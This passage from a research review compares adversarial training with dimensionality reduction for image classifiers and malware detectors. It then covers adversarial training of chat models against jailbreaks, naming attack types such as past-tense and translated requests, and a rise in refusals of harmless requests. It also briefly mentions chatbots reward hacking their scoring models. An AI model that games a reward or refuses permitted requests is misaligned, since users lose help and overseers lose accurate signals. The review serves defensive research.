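When the attacker used an ordinary network, the embedding beat adversarial training by six points under the ℓ∞ attack and by less than two under the others. The gap was very large only with the better-informed attacker, whose attacks on the two defences weren't equally good. This attacker could copy the adversarially trained network exactly and use its gradients, but could attack the embedding only through a neural network that imitated it. The embedding's high scores may just mean that the imitation was poor.

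The adversarial training in this table was also the early kind that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained on PGD examples, kept 88.50% accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. That budget is twice the largest change allowed in the table, and the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

### White-box tests on digits

The closest available thing to a fair white-box comparison between PCA and adversarial training combines results from two papers. In tests by Bhagoji and colleagues, a fully connected MNIST network with 40 PCA coordinates kept about 49% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.11. Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, trained a fully connected network on PGD examples, and it kept 49.8% accuracy under 40-step PGD with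 a budget of 0.3.

Adversarial training therefore matched PCA while facing a stronger attack with nearly three times the budget. However, it reduced the network's clean accuracy to 66.4%, compared with 96.71% for the PCA network. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.05, the PCA network still recognised about 87% of digits, more than the adversarially trained network recognised without any attack. For a small fully connected network facing very small changes, PCA could be the better choice.

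Adversarial training clearly protects convolutional networks better than PCA does. After adversarial training, Rao and colleagues' convolutional network had 97.5% accuracy on clean inputs and 78.9% under PGD at 0.3, whereas PCA has given convolutional networks almost no protection.

Carlini and Wagner used one strong ℓ2 attack on ten detection methods in 2017, including some that trained on adversarial examples. One of these, from Grosse and colleagues, adds an eleventh class to the ten digits and trains the network to put adversarial examples there. It detected 98.5% of adversarial digits when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who did know succeeded every time, and the average change needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26, or about 10%. This increase is slightly larger than the one PCA achieved for a convolutional network under the same attack. But this detector was trained on a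 fixed set of adversarial examples, so the result is weak evidence about training that generates new ones against the network at every step.

### A test on medical images

The same limitation affects a comparison on breast-cancer images. Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Dynamic Risk Assessment*, used a pre-trained convolutional network to extract features and a fully connected network to classify them. They attacked this model with FGSM, PGD and another multi-step method, then counted how many of the resulting adversarial examples each defence classified correctly:

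| Defence | Adversarial examples corrected |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 92.0% |
| Autoencoder in front of the whole model | 70.5% |
| Encoder between the two networks, with a new classifier | 64.3% |
| Autoencoder between the two networks | 60.4% |

The adversarially trained model had already seen these examples in training, so its 92.0% partly measures memory.

Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues then computed new adversarial examples on the defended models, and found them easy to produce for the adversarially trained model. For the models with dimensionality reduction, they report that the changes became visible, and conclude that those models were more robust. They based this conclusion on a few pictures and did not give success rates or the size of the changes. Gu and Rigazio had found with digits that an autoencoder can make attacks easier.

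Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues also tested a defence that stores past inputs and looks for the series of similar images that an attacker typically submits. It detected 99.5% of attempts, but an attacker with a copy of the model could search for an adversarial image privately and submit only the finished one.

### A teacher that sees less

The best reported result for dimensionality reduction on photographs comes from a master's thesis, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness Through Model Optimization on Clean Data* (Yang, 2024), which trains two networks, a teacher and a student, together on unaltered images. The teacher's first layer moves across each image four pixels at a time, reducing a 32 × 32 grid of positions to 8 × 8. The student receives the image at full resolution and learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Only the student is needed after training, so the finished classifier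 doesn't reduce its input.

Yang compared the student with an ordinary WideResNet and an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.11% | 6.06% |
| Student of a low-dimensional teacher | 93.30% | 42.40% |
| PGD training | 88.83% | 45.83% |

If these figures are right, the student comes within 3.5 points of PGD training's robustness and has 4.5 points more clean accuracy, and training it doesn't involve generating attacks.

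The results for ordinary networks are a reason to doubt this. An undefended network should keep almost no accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, yet Yang's ordinary vision transformer kept 19.51%. In an earlier chapter of the thesis, 20-step PGD reduced an ordinary ResNet-50 to 0%, but in the chapter on the teacher and student, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 16.72% under what should be the same attack. The attacks in the teacher and student chapter were probably too weak, at least on Yang's own networks. The figure for PGD training looks normal, since it is close to the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for Mądry and colleagues' network.

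Comparing defences under the same attack can be misleading. In the earlier chapter, Yang trained a ResNet-50 with a high softmax temperature, a method closely related to defensive distillation. At a temperature of 150, the model kept 94.52% accuracy under 20-step PGD, about twice the figure for PGD training in the same thesis, but only 6.17% under the gradient-free Square Attack.

Comparing defences under the same attack is only fair if the attack works properly on all of them, and Huang and colleagues give another case where it did not. An earlier study had reported 46.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a small classifier built on the features of a frozen diffusion model. That classifier adds random noise to every image, and when Huang and colleagues averaged gradients over the noise, its accuracy fell to 17.3%.

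### Does PCA help an adversarially trained network?

Bhagoji and colleagues suggested combining PCA with adversarial training, because PCA reduced the success of attacks without making it negligible, but they left this for future work. There is good reason to expect little from the combination, because the two methods partly have the same effect.

Their analysis of linear support vector machines shows precisely how PCA contributes to this. Training penalises the square of each weight. If a transformation shrinks one direction in the data by a factor of ten before training, the classifier needs a weight ten times as large to use that direction to the same extent, so the penalty is 100 times as large. Removing the direction amounts to an infinite penalty. Adversarial training also penalises weights that an attacker can exploit, but it takes the attacker's budget and the labels into account.

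Suppose a low-variance feature is typically +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. If an attacker can change it by 0.2, they can reverse it, so an adversarially trained model would learn to ignore it. If the attacker can change it by only 0.01, the feature is still reliable and the model would keep using it. PCA might discard the feature in both cases, because it selects only by variance.

PCA also doesn't let a fully connected network with the same layer widths compute any new functions, since the network's first layer could learn the same projection. PCA therefore can't reduce the lowest achievable adversarial loss on the training data. It could still help by making training easier or reducing overfitting.

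Rao and colleagues tested the combination on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They built the projection into the network's input layer, so PGD attacked the original pixels through it in both training and testing. They also widened the other layers to make up for the capacity lost to the smaller input. In the adversarially trained networks, clean accuracy and accuracy under 40-step PGD fell significantly, although Rao and colleagues show this only in a graph.

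They explain the result by their network's structure. A linear part switches gates on or off, and another part computes the answer through the open gates. Each gate switches at a flat boundary in the space of images. Adversarial training moved these boundaries further from the data, so an attacker had to make larger changes to flip a gate. They argue that PCA does the opposite because it minimises the distance between the data and a flat surface.

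PCA keeps the data close to the surface it projects onto, but this surface is different from the gates' boundaries, so PCA doesn't bring the data close to those boundaries. A gate that responds to a high-variance direction would have many images far from its boundary on either side.

A simpler possible explanation for MNIST is that PCA mixes the pixels together before the network can learn to round each one to black or white, which would undo most of an attacker's changes. This explanation is less convincing for Fashion-MNIST, which has many intermediate shades of grey.

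The experiment is also weak evidence for a general rule. Even without PCA, adversarial training cut the fully connected network's clean accuracy from 97.7% to 66.4% on MNIST and from 88.6% to 62.6% on Fashion-MNIST. Losing information through PCA may hurt a network that already performs poorly more than it would hurt a better one.

PCA can also guide adversarial training without removing anything from the input. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) uses it to choose which directions the training attacks emphasise. Training worked well both with attacks that covered all directions equally and with attacks concentrated on low-variance directions. The network can then learn which low-variance directions to use, whereas a PCA defence would discard them all.

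### Reducing features instead of pixels

*A Computationally Efficient Method for Defending Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks* (2019) says that PCA is weak against FGSM because it ignores the classification task. PCA on raw pixels keeps whatever varies most, which may be the background or the lighting. A trained network's features already help separate the classes, so their highest-variance directions are much more likely to matter for the answer.

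Huang and colleagues tested this on adversarially trained WideResNets for CIFAR-10. They worked with the features that the network passes to its final classification layer:

1. Run clean images through the network and apply PCA to their features.
2. Run an attacked image through the network and keep only the part of its features that lies along the top K components.
3. Pass the result to the final layer and record whether the answer is correct.

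As K increased, clean accuracy gradually returned to its original level. Robust accuracy rose at first and then fell, so the network did better on attacked images when some of the later components were missing. Huang and colleagues suggest that adversarial changes may disproportionately affect the less important components.

| Training | Components for 99% of original clean accuracy | Components at highest robust accuracy |
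|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 14 | 9 |
| With diffusion alignment | 42 | 22 |
| With synthetic images | 11 | 11 |
| With both | 15 | 23 |

This network has 640 features, but a handful of directions contain nearly all the information needed for classification. That makes sense with ten classes, because their average features, measured from their common centre, span at most nine dimensions. But the most robust networks don't necessarily use the fewest components, since alignment with a diffusion model's features improved robustness while raising both numbers in the table.

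It is too early to treat this as a defence. The procedure projects the features of attacked images, but the attacks seem to have targeted the network without the projection. If so, they were transfer attacks on the projected network. Because the projection is linear, an attacker could compute gradients through it, and some of the improvement may then disappear.

*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* builds a defence on learned features by applying a series of PCA steps inside the network and updating them during training. The whole defence is differentiable when in use, so its reported resistance to white-box attacks doesn't depend on blocking gradients. However, its task is novelty detection, not telling many classes apart.

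Yang's thesis offers a more direct comparison between reducing pixels and reducing features. For CIFAR-100, Yang built the low-dimensional teacher in several ways and tested each version with 20-step PGD:

| How the teacher reduces the image | Teacher, clean | Teacher, PGD | Student, clean | Student, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 82.79% | 4.99% | 83.69% | 6.30% |
| Shrinks the image itself | 56.23% | 7.00% | 62.46% | 11.30% |
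| Shrinks the first layer's output | 62.99% | 12.31% | 68.81% | 17.96% |
| Learns the reduction in the first layer | 67.74% | 14.64% | 73.20% | 20.55% |

The absolute figures are as doubtful as those for CIFAR-10, but the comparison between methods is still informative. Of the three reductions, shrinking the image gave the worst result on every measure and learning what to keep gave the best. Reducing the grid further, from 8 × 8 to 4 × 4, lowered the student's clean accuracy to 56.44% but left its accuracy under PGD almost unchanged at 20.58%.

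The student was more robust than its teacher, which is strange because the student's robustness is supposed to come from the teacher's low-dimensional input. Yang found a related effect when training an ordinary ResNet-50 on a low-dimensional teacher's labels, including the mistaken ones. Yang suspects that the benefit comes from leaving out the hardest training examples. If so, a better way of choosing examples might work without dimensionality reduction.

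### The approaches side by side

In the next table, white-box figures are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Transfer figures come from Wang and colleagues' ℓ∞ test on MNIST, in which the attacker used an ordinary network as the substitute. "No match" means no directly comparable figure exists, and where possible the cell also gives the nearest available result.

| | Adversarial training | Added components | Capacity, without adversarial training | Dimensionality reduction |
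|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box accuracy | 44.04% in 2018, 73.71% in 2024 | 0–9% for thermometer encoding, activation pruning and PixelDefend | 3.5% for a wide network under PGD | No match; almost no gain for convolutional networks on MNIST |
| Transfer accuracy | 89.09% | 87.06% for distillation | No match | 95.25% for locally linear embedding |
| Clean accuracy lost | About 8 points on average on CIFAR-10, 2–4 for a good recent network | No match; none for distillation on MNIST | None; widening the network added 2.5 points | No match; usually 0.5–2 points for PCA on simpler data |
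| Training cost | About 9 times as much per step | About twice as much for distillation | Grows with the network | Small for PCA; DrLIM needs an extra convolutional network |
| Extra cost in use | None | None for distillation, large for diffusion purification | Grows with the network | One matrix multiplication for PCA |
| Kind of guarantee | None; relies on tests with strong attacks | None for the defences listed here | None; the law of robustness gives only a necessary condition | Provable for a linear classifier, with or without the reduction |

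The transfer results favour dimensionality reduction, but transfer attacks are the least demanding test in the table. Distillation also does well against them, but Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack defeated it completely.

The missing white-box figure matters more. RobustBench can't provide one for every kind of defence because, as Huang and colleagues note, it excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation on each input. This rules out most purification methods and the noisy linear mapping from 2016. Ordinary PCA does neither, so the rule would allow a network that uses it.

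## Do the findings hold for malware detectors and language models?

Wang and colleagues mainly had malware detection in mind, since a security product can't rely on attackers never learning how it works. Adversarial training can protect malware detectors and language models, but only if it covers the changes an attacker can make. Those changes are harder to define for programs and sentences than for pixels. Larger language models are not reliably more robust, and there is little evidence on dimensionality reduction outside images.

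### What changes when the input is a program

A malware detector usually works from a list of features, such as which files a program opens. Researchers call the set of possible programs the problem space and the set of possible feature lists the feature space. An attacker who knows the detector can compute a change to the features that would fool it, but still needs a working program with the changed features.

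Many malware features are either 0 or 1, so an attacker can't change them by a small amount. Some changes are also impractical. Malware may stop working if it no longer opens a certain file, but opening an extra file usually does it no harm.

In another respect, the attacker has more freedom than with images. A perturbation budget for photographs approximates the requirement that the picture still look the same to a person. Modified malware doesn't have to resemble the original program, only to do the same damage. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that padding a program with useless content can change almost any feature that a detector reads from the file without running it. A limit of ten changed features is therefore a convenience for researchers that a real attacker can ignore.

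### The 2017 malware experiment

Wang and colleagues tested random feature nullification, which blanks out randomly chosen inputs, on Windows activity logs from 14,679 malware variants and 17,399 benign programs. Each program had 10,000 features, each recording whether an event or short sequence of events had occurred. They kept 3,000 malicious and 3,000 benign programs for testing.

Their attack used the sign of the gradient to choose up to ten features to add to each malicious program. It could not remove features, and it did not change benign programs. They computed the changes directly on each defended network, which is a harder test than the transfer attacks in the group's other papers.

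| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered programs | Error on altered malware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.99% | 70.00% |
| Dropout | 93.16% | 86.04% |
| Adversarial training | 92.68% | 73.93% |
| Feature nullification | 93.08% | 37.70% |
| Nullification and adversarial training | 94.81% | 31.23% |

Adversarial training made the malware detector slightly worse under attack, although it helped considerably on handwritten digits in the same paper. Wang and colleagues thought this supported their view that adversarial training protects only against examples the network has already seen. But they were considering the early, one-step methods, which also failed against stronger attacks on images.

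The result for nullification depends on a weak attack. The nullification layer blanked out 80% of the features, and the attacker guessed a single random mask. The gradient is zero for every feature that mask removes, so the attacker could choose from only about 2,000 of the 10,000 features. On average, two of the ten most damaging additions would be among those 2,000. An attacker who averaged gradients over many masks could consider all 10,000.

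The real mask would still remove about eight of every ten added features, but an attacker who added 50 would have ten left on average, as many as the test allowed against the undefended network. This is a small obstacle for malware that can carry extra content freely.

Blanking out 80% of the input lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the logs must contain a lot of redundant information. Blanking out 90% lowered accuracy to 90.88% and the error on altered malware to 35.14%.

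### Training on changes a program can make

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, studied a model from a commercial antivirus product. The model reads a report of what a program did while running on an isolated test computer. According to the researchers, an attacker who must keep the malware working could add entries of any type to this report and replace most of them, but could not remove any.

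They then trained an attacking agent, a program that learns by trial and error which of these changes to make:

1. The agent alters malware reports until the model accepts them as harmless or the agent runs out of changes.
2. The altered reports go into a pool, still labelled as malware.
3. The model trains on a mixture of original and altered reports.
4. The agent attacks the updated model, and the cycle repeats 15 times.

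To test the finished model, they trained a new agent from scratch and used held-out programs. The average report had about 1,000 entries, and the agent could make 1,000 or 2,000 changes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success, 1,000 changes | Attack success, 2,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.0% | 73.8% | 80.2% |
| Adversarial, using gradients | 99.1% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| Adversarial, using feasible changes | 99.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

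Gradient-based adversarial training barely helped because many of the changes it produced don't correspond to any working program. The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues still applies, but the set of allowed changes has to be those malware authors can make, rather than a ball around the input.

A near-zero attack success rate is far better than any result on CIFAR-10, probably partly because the attacker was restricted. A detector can learn to rely on entries that an attacker can't remove or replace. As training progressed, the model did give more weight to the system functions a program looks up, the only type of entry the attacker could add to but not replace.

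Some caution is still needed because the new agent had the same list of permitted changes as the one used in training, and its failure to find an evasion doesn't prove that none exists. The malware also came from only three families and ran without an internet connection. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues altered the reports directly because running every altered program would have taken about seven years instead of 45 hours. They checked by hand on a few programs that such changes were possible.

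*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) reports much weaker protection for detectors that examine Windows program files. After three detectors were trained on altered malware, the same attack still succeeded 55.33%, 83.10% and 50.68% of the time. These detectors were trained on examples collected beforehand, while the antivirus model was trained on new ones in every round. That may explain some of the difference, though the detectors and the permitted changes also differed.

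### Realistic examples are not always better

Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, found that defenders should not always train Android malware detectors on realistic changes, contrary to what the antivirus result suggests. They trained more than 1,000 detectors and tested them with two attacks that produce realistic changes. PK-Greedy uses full knowledge of the detector, while EvadeDroid uses none.

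For a deep network with a large, sparse set of features, the robust accuracy gained from training was:

| Attack used in training | Tested with PK-Greedy | Tested with EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|
| PK-Greedy | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| JSMA, which alters features without regard to realism | 59.3% | 48.4% |

Training on PK-Greedy gave almost no protection against EvadeDroid, the other realistic attack, while training on unrealistic changes protected against both. This is probably because PK-Greedy explores only some of the changes an app could undergo, and EvadeDroid makes others. The antivirus agent could use every type of change on the researchers' list. A useful training attack has to cover most of what real attackers can do, and it may matter less if it also covers some impossible changes.

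EvadeDroid also usually did better than PK-Greedy against deep networks trained on PGD, although it requires no knowledge of them. This would be a warning sign of obfuscated gradients with images, but with apps it may only mean that the two attacks can make different changes.

The study also offers some support for using fewer dimensions. Bostani and colleagues compared the large, sparse feature set with a smaller, denser one, training 20 deep networks on each with JSMA. Against PK-Greedy, 17 of the networks using the small set gained more than 50% of the available robustness, compared with 12 of those using the large set. For a linear classifier trained on EvadeDroid, the gain against PK-Greedy was 31.7% with the small set and 0.5% with the large one. They suggest that the training attack can explore a smaller space more thoroughly.

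This argument differs from the one Wang and colleagues made in 2016, because the smaller feature set helps adversarial training instead of replacing it. But an undefended deep network performed worse with the smaller set. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed malware and false alarms, was 82.8, compared with 88.9 for the larger set. The two sets differ in density as well as size, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

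Training with realistic attacks is also slow. Generating a PGD or JSMA example takes less than a tenth of a second, while a realistic attack on an actual app takes more than 200 seconds. Applying the equivalent changes to the features instead reduces this to about one second, but one pass through the training data can still take 15 hours.

### Adversarial training with words

Adversarial training aims to make an image classifier keep the same answer when its input changes slightly, whereas defenders usually use it to teach a chat model to refuse requests for harmful content, however the user words them.

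The training program can carry out the inner maximisation, the search for the most damaging input, over either actual text or the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts tokens. Searching over text means trying many candidate wordings, which is very slow when repeated throughout training. The embedding method is faster because the numbers vary continuously, which lets the program follow gradients as it does with pixels, but the result usually doesn't correspond to a real word.

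Training on such non-words can still help against real text. Replacing one word with another moves the embedding, and training covers the replacement if its perturbations can reach that far. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model that performs linear regression. The upper bound on that model's error under attacks on the original input falls as training allows larger embedding perturbations. This makes the method plausible for real language models, though they are far more complicated.

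### The distribution gap

A user can also rewrite a whole sentence, which small changes to the embeddings of the original words don't cover. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, observe that models trained to resist elaborate attacks can still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. They attribute this to a gap between the few prompts used in training and the variety people could write. A better search for attacks around each training prompt doesn't close this gap if the training set lacks the right prompts.

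*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving more weight to the hardest training examples, but this doesn't add the missing prompts either.

Distributional adversarial training (DAT), the method of Hu and colleagues, gets more varied prompts from a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model learns which responses follow a prompt. A diffusion language model learns prompts and responses together, so it can also propose prompts that fit a given response. Hu and colleagues used it to expand a standard set of harmful requests to 1,600 training prompts, 16 for each type of behaviour. They then perturbed the embeddings of these prompts during training. The loss for each prompt x is

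log p(harmful response | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ)

where δ is the perturbation. The attack raises this loss and training lowers it. A further term penalises the model for changing its answers to ordinary requests. Without it, a model could become robust by refusing everything, much as an image classifier can by always giving the same label.

Hu and colleagues tested Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, on 100 harmful requests. They used five attacks, one of which also takes its prompts from a diffusion model. They counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded. XSTest measures how often a model answers harmless requests that look risky.

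| Training | Any attack succeeded | Diffusion attack | Best of the other four attacks | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 98% | 99% | 0.660 |
| Embedding perturbations only | 88% | 88% | 13% | 0.464 |
| MixAT, which also searches over text | 77% | 77% | 4% | 0.456 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 88% | 23% | 88% | 0.536 |
| DAT | 36% | 32% | 8% | 0.464 |

The overall attack success rate against DAT is less than half that against MixAT, the best earlier method. The new prompts are not enough without embedding perturbations, as the fourth row shows. But DAT's whole advantage comes from the diffusion attack, which uses the same technique that generated DAT's training prompts. MixAT did slightly better on the other four attacks. The test requests were new, so DAT did learn something general about prompts of this kind. The five attacks did not include translation or the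 past tense, two of the failures that motivated the work.

However, the XSTest score fell by 0.196, which means the model stopped answering about three in ten of the harmless requests it used to answer. Embedding perturbations alone caused the same fall, so the diffusion prompts did not add to it on this model. On Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba, DAT reduced the overall attack success rate from 100% to 18%, while MixAT reduced it to 75%. The XSTest score fell from 0.748 to 0.464 with DAT and to 0.544 with embedding perturbations alone.

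*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) reports that two other defences that work on a model's internal signals also come with sharp increases in refusals of borderline harmless requests: latent adversarial training, which perturbs those signals, and circuit breakers, which redirect the ones associated with harmful output. Circuit breakers kept a high XSTest score in Hu and colleagues' comparison, but their training had used XSTest.

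As with synthetic photographs, more training data helped. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of the diffusion attack fell from 54% to 22%. The choice of prompts mattered more than the number. Sixteen prompts that rarely worked on the undefended model gave 39% robustness, less than the 46% from a single effective prompt.

### Teaching a model to turn back

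DAT still trains the model towards a fixed refusal. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, argue that this mainly teaches the model how to begin its answer. The model writes one token at a time, and a loss measured along a fixed refusal doesn't measure what the model does once it has started to comply. They prove that two models can have the same training loss even if one always stops a harmful answer it has started and the other never does. The proof assumes that the model's behaviour at each point can vary independently, which isn't true of a real network with shared weights, but they also found the weakness in a DAT-trained Qwen2.5-14B.

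Their method uses two copies of the model. The student receives the attacked request and writes an answer. The teacher, a frozen copy, receives the original request, sometimes with an instruction to refuse. At each token of a harmful answer, training pulls the student's probabilities p towards the teacher's probabilities q by reducing

Σ p · ln(p/q)

Suppose that midway through an answer, the student gives a probability of 0.9 to continuing and 0.1 to turning back, while the teacher gives 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.15. If training moves the student to 0.3 and 0.7, the loss falls to 0.03.

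Akhondzadeh and colleagues report lower attack success than DAT on two models, with little loss of accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The trained models still refuse too many harmless requests. The method also leaves out any harmful request that the teacher would answer, so it strengthens existing refusals but can't add new ones.

As with generating new adversarial images at every training step, the aim is to correct the mistakes the model is currently making.

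### Does size help a language model?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. Most of their tests used classification tasks, such as detecting spam, where it is clear whether an attack has succeeded.

Without adversarial training, the benefit of a larger model depended on the task. When models classified film reviews as positive or negative, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion weights. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

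Chat models that had already had safety training became steadily more robust with size. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each safety example, as they did in adversarial training. Five rounds of adversarial training cut attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall. Any lead in robustness they had at the start persisted but did not grow.

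Larger models were also more robust when the attack changed a slightly different part of the prompt from the one changed in training. When the difference was greater, models of every size failed.

Comparisons between unrelated models are less informative because the models differ in training as well as size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that size did not predict robustness, and that their ranking depended on how success was measured. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that the smallest model in each family was the most robust to one kind of disturbance to its reasoning.

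This broadly matches the evidence from images, where size helps mainly in combination with adversarial training. It is uncertain whether size will eventually favour defenders. At every size that Howe and colleagues tested, an attacker could cancel out a doubling of the defender's training computation by less than doubling their own. However, larger models took more computation to attack. If that trend continues and attackers keep using the same methods, defence could eventually take less computation than attack.

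### Accuracy, smoothness and transfer outside images

Adversarial training nearly always reduces clean accuracy on photographs, but does so less consistently on other data. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved. Bostani and colleagues' deep networks kept their F1 scores with the large feature set, although one linear classifier's score fell from 86.1 to 72.6. Adversarial training can also make chat models worse in ways that standard tests of knowledge don't measure. DAT barely changed Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

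Training against several attacks may also work better with text than in the image experiments, where covering more than one norm reduced robust accuracy. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studied models that rank search results or score a chatbot's answers. As with images, training against one kind of change often failed to protect against others. But combining training methods could protect against an attack better than training aimed at that attack, and could also improve ordinary performance. Using the adversarially trained answer-scoring models to train a chatbot also reduced reward hacking, in which the chatbot earns high scores without giving better answers.

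Smoothness seems less useful as a guide to robustness when features are 0 or 1. Bostani and colleagues measured how often random changes altered a detector's output. For a decision tree, which classifies inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests, this measure barely changed between two training budgets, from 0.16 to 0.13, while robust accuracy fell from 58.1% to 18.8%. Random changes can miss the particular features an attacker would use, so the measure is a poor substitute for the worst-case smoothness in the law of robustness.

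Adversarial examples also transfer less well between malware detectors than between image classifiers. In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that programs altered to evade one detector were generally less effective against others, and that an ensemble of detectors could reduce the damage. Malware detectors can examine quite different properties of a program, whereas image classifiers all use the same pixels and tend to share weaknesses. An attacker who knows every detector in the ensemble could still try to evade them all at once.
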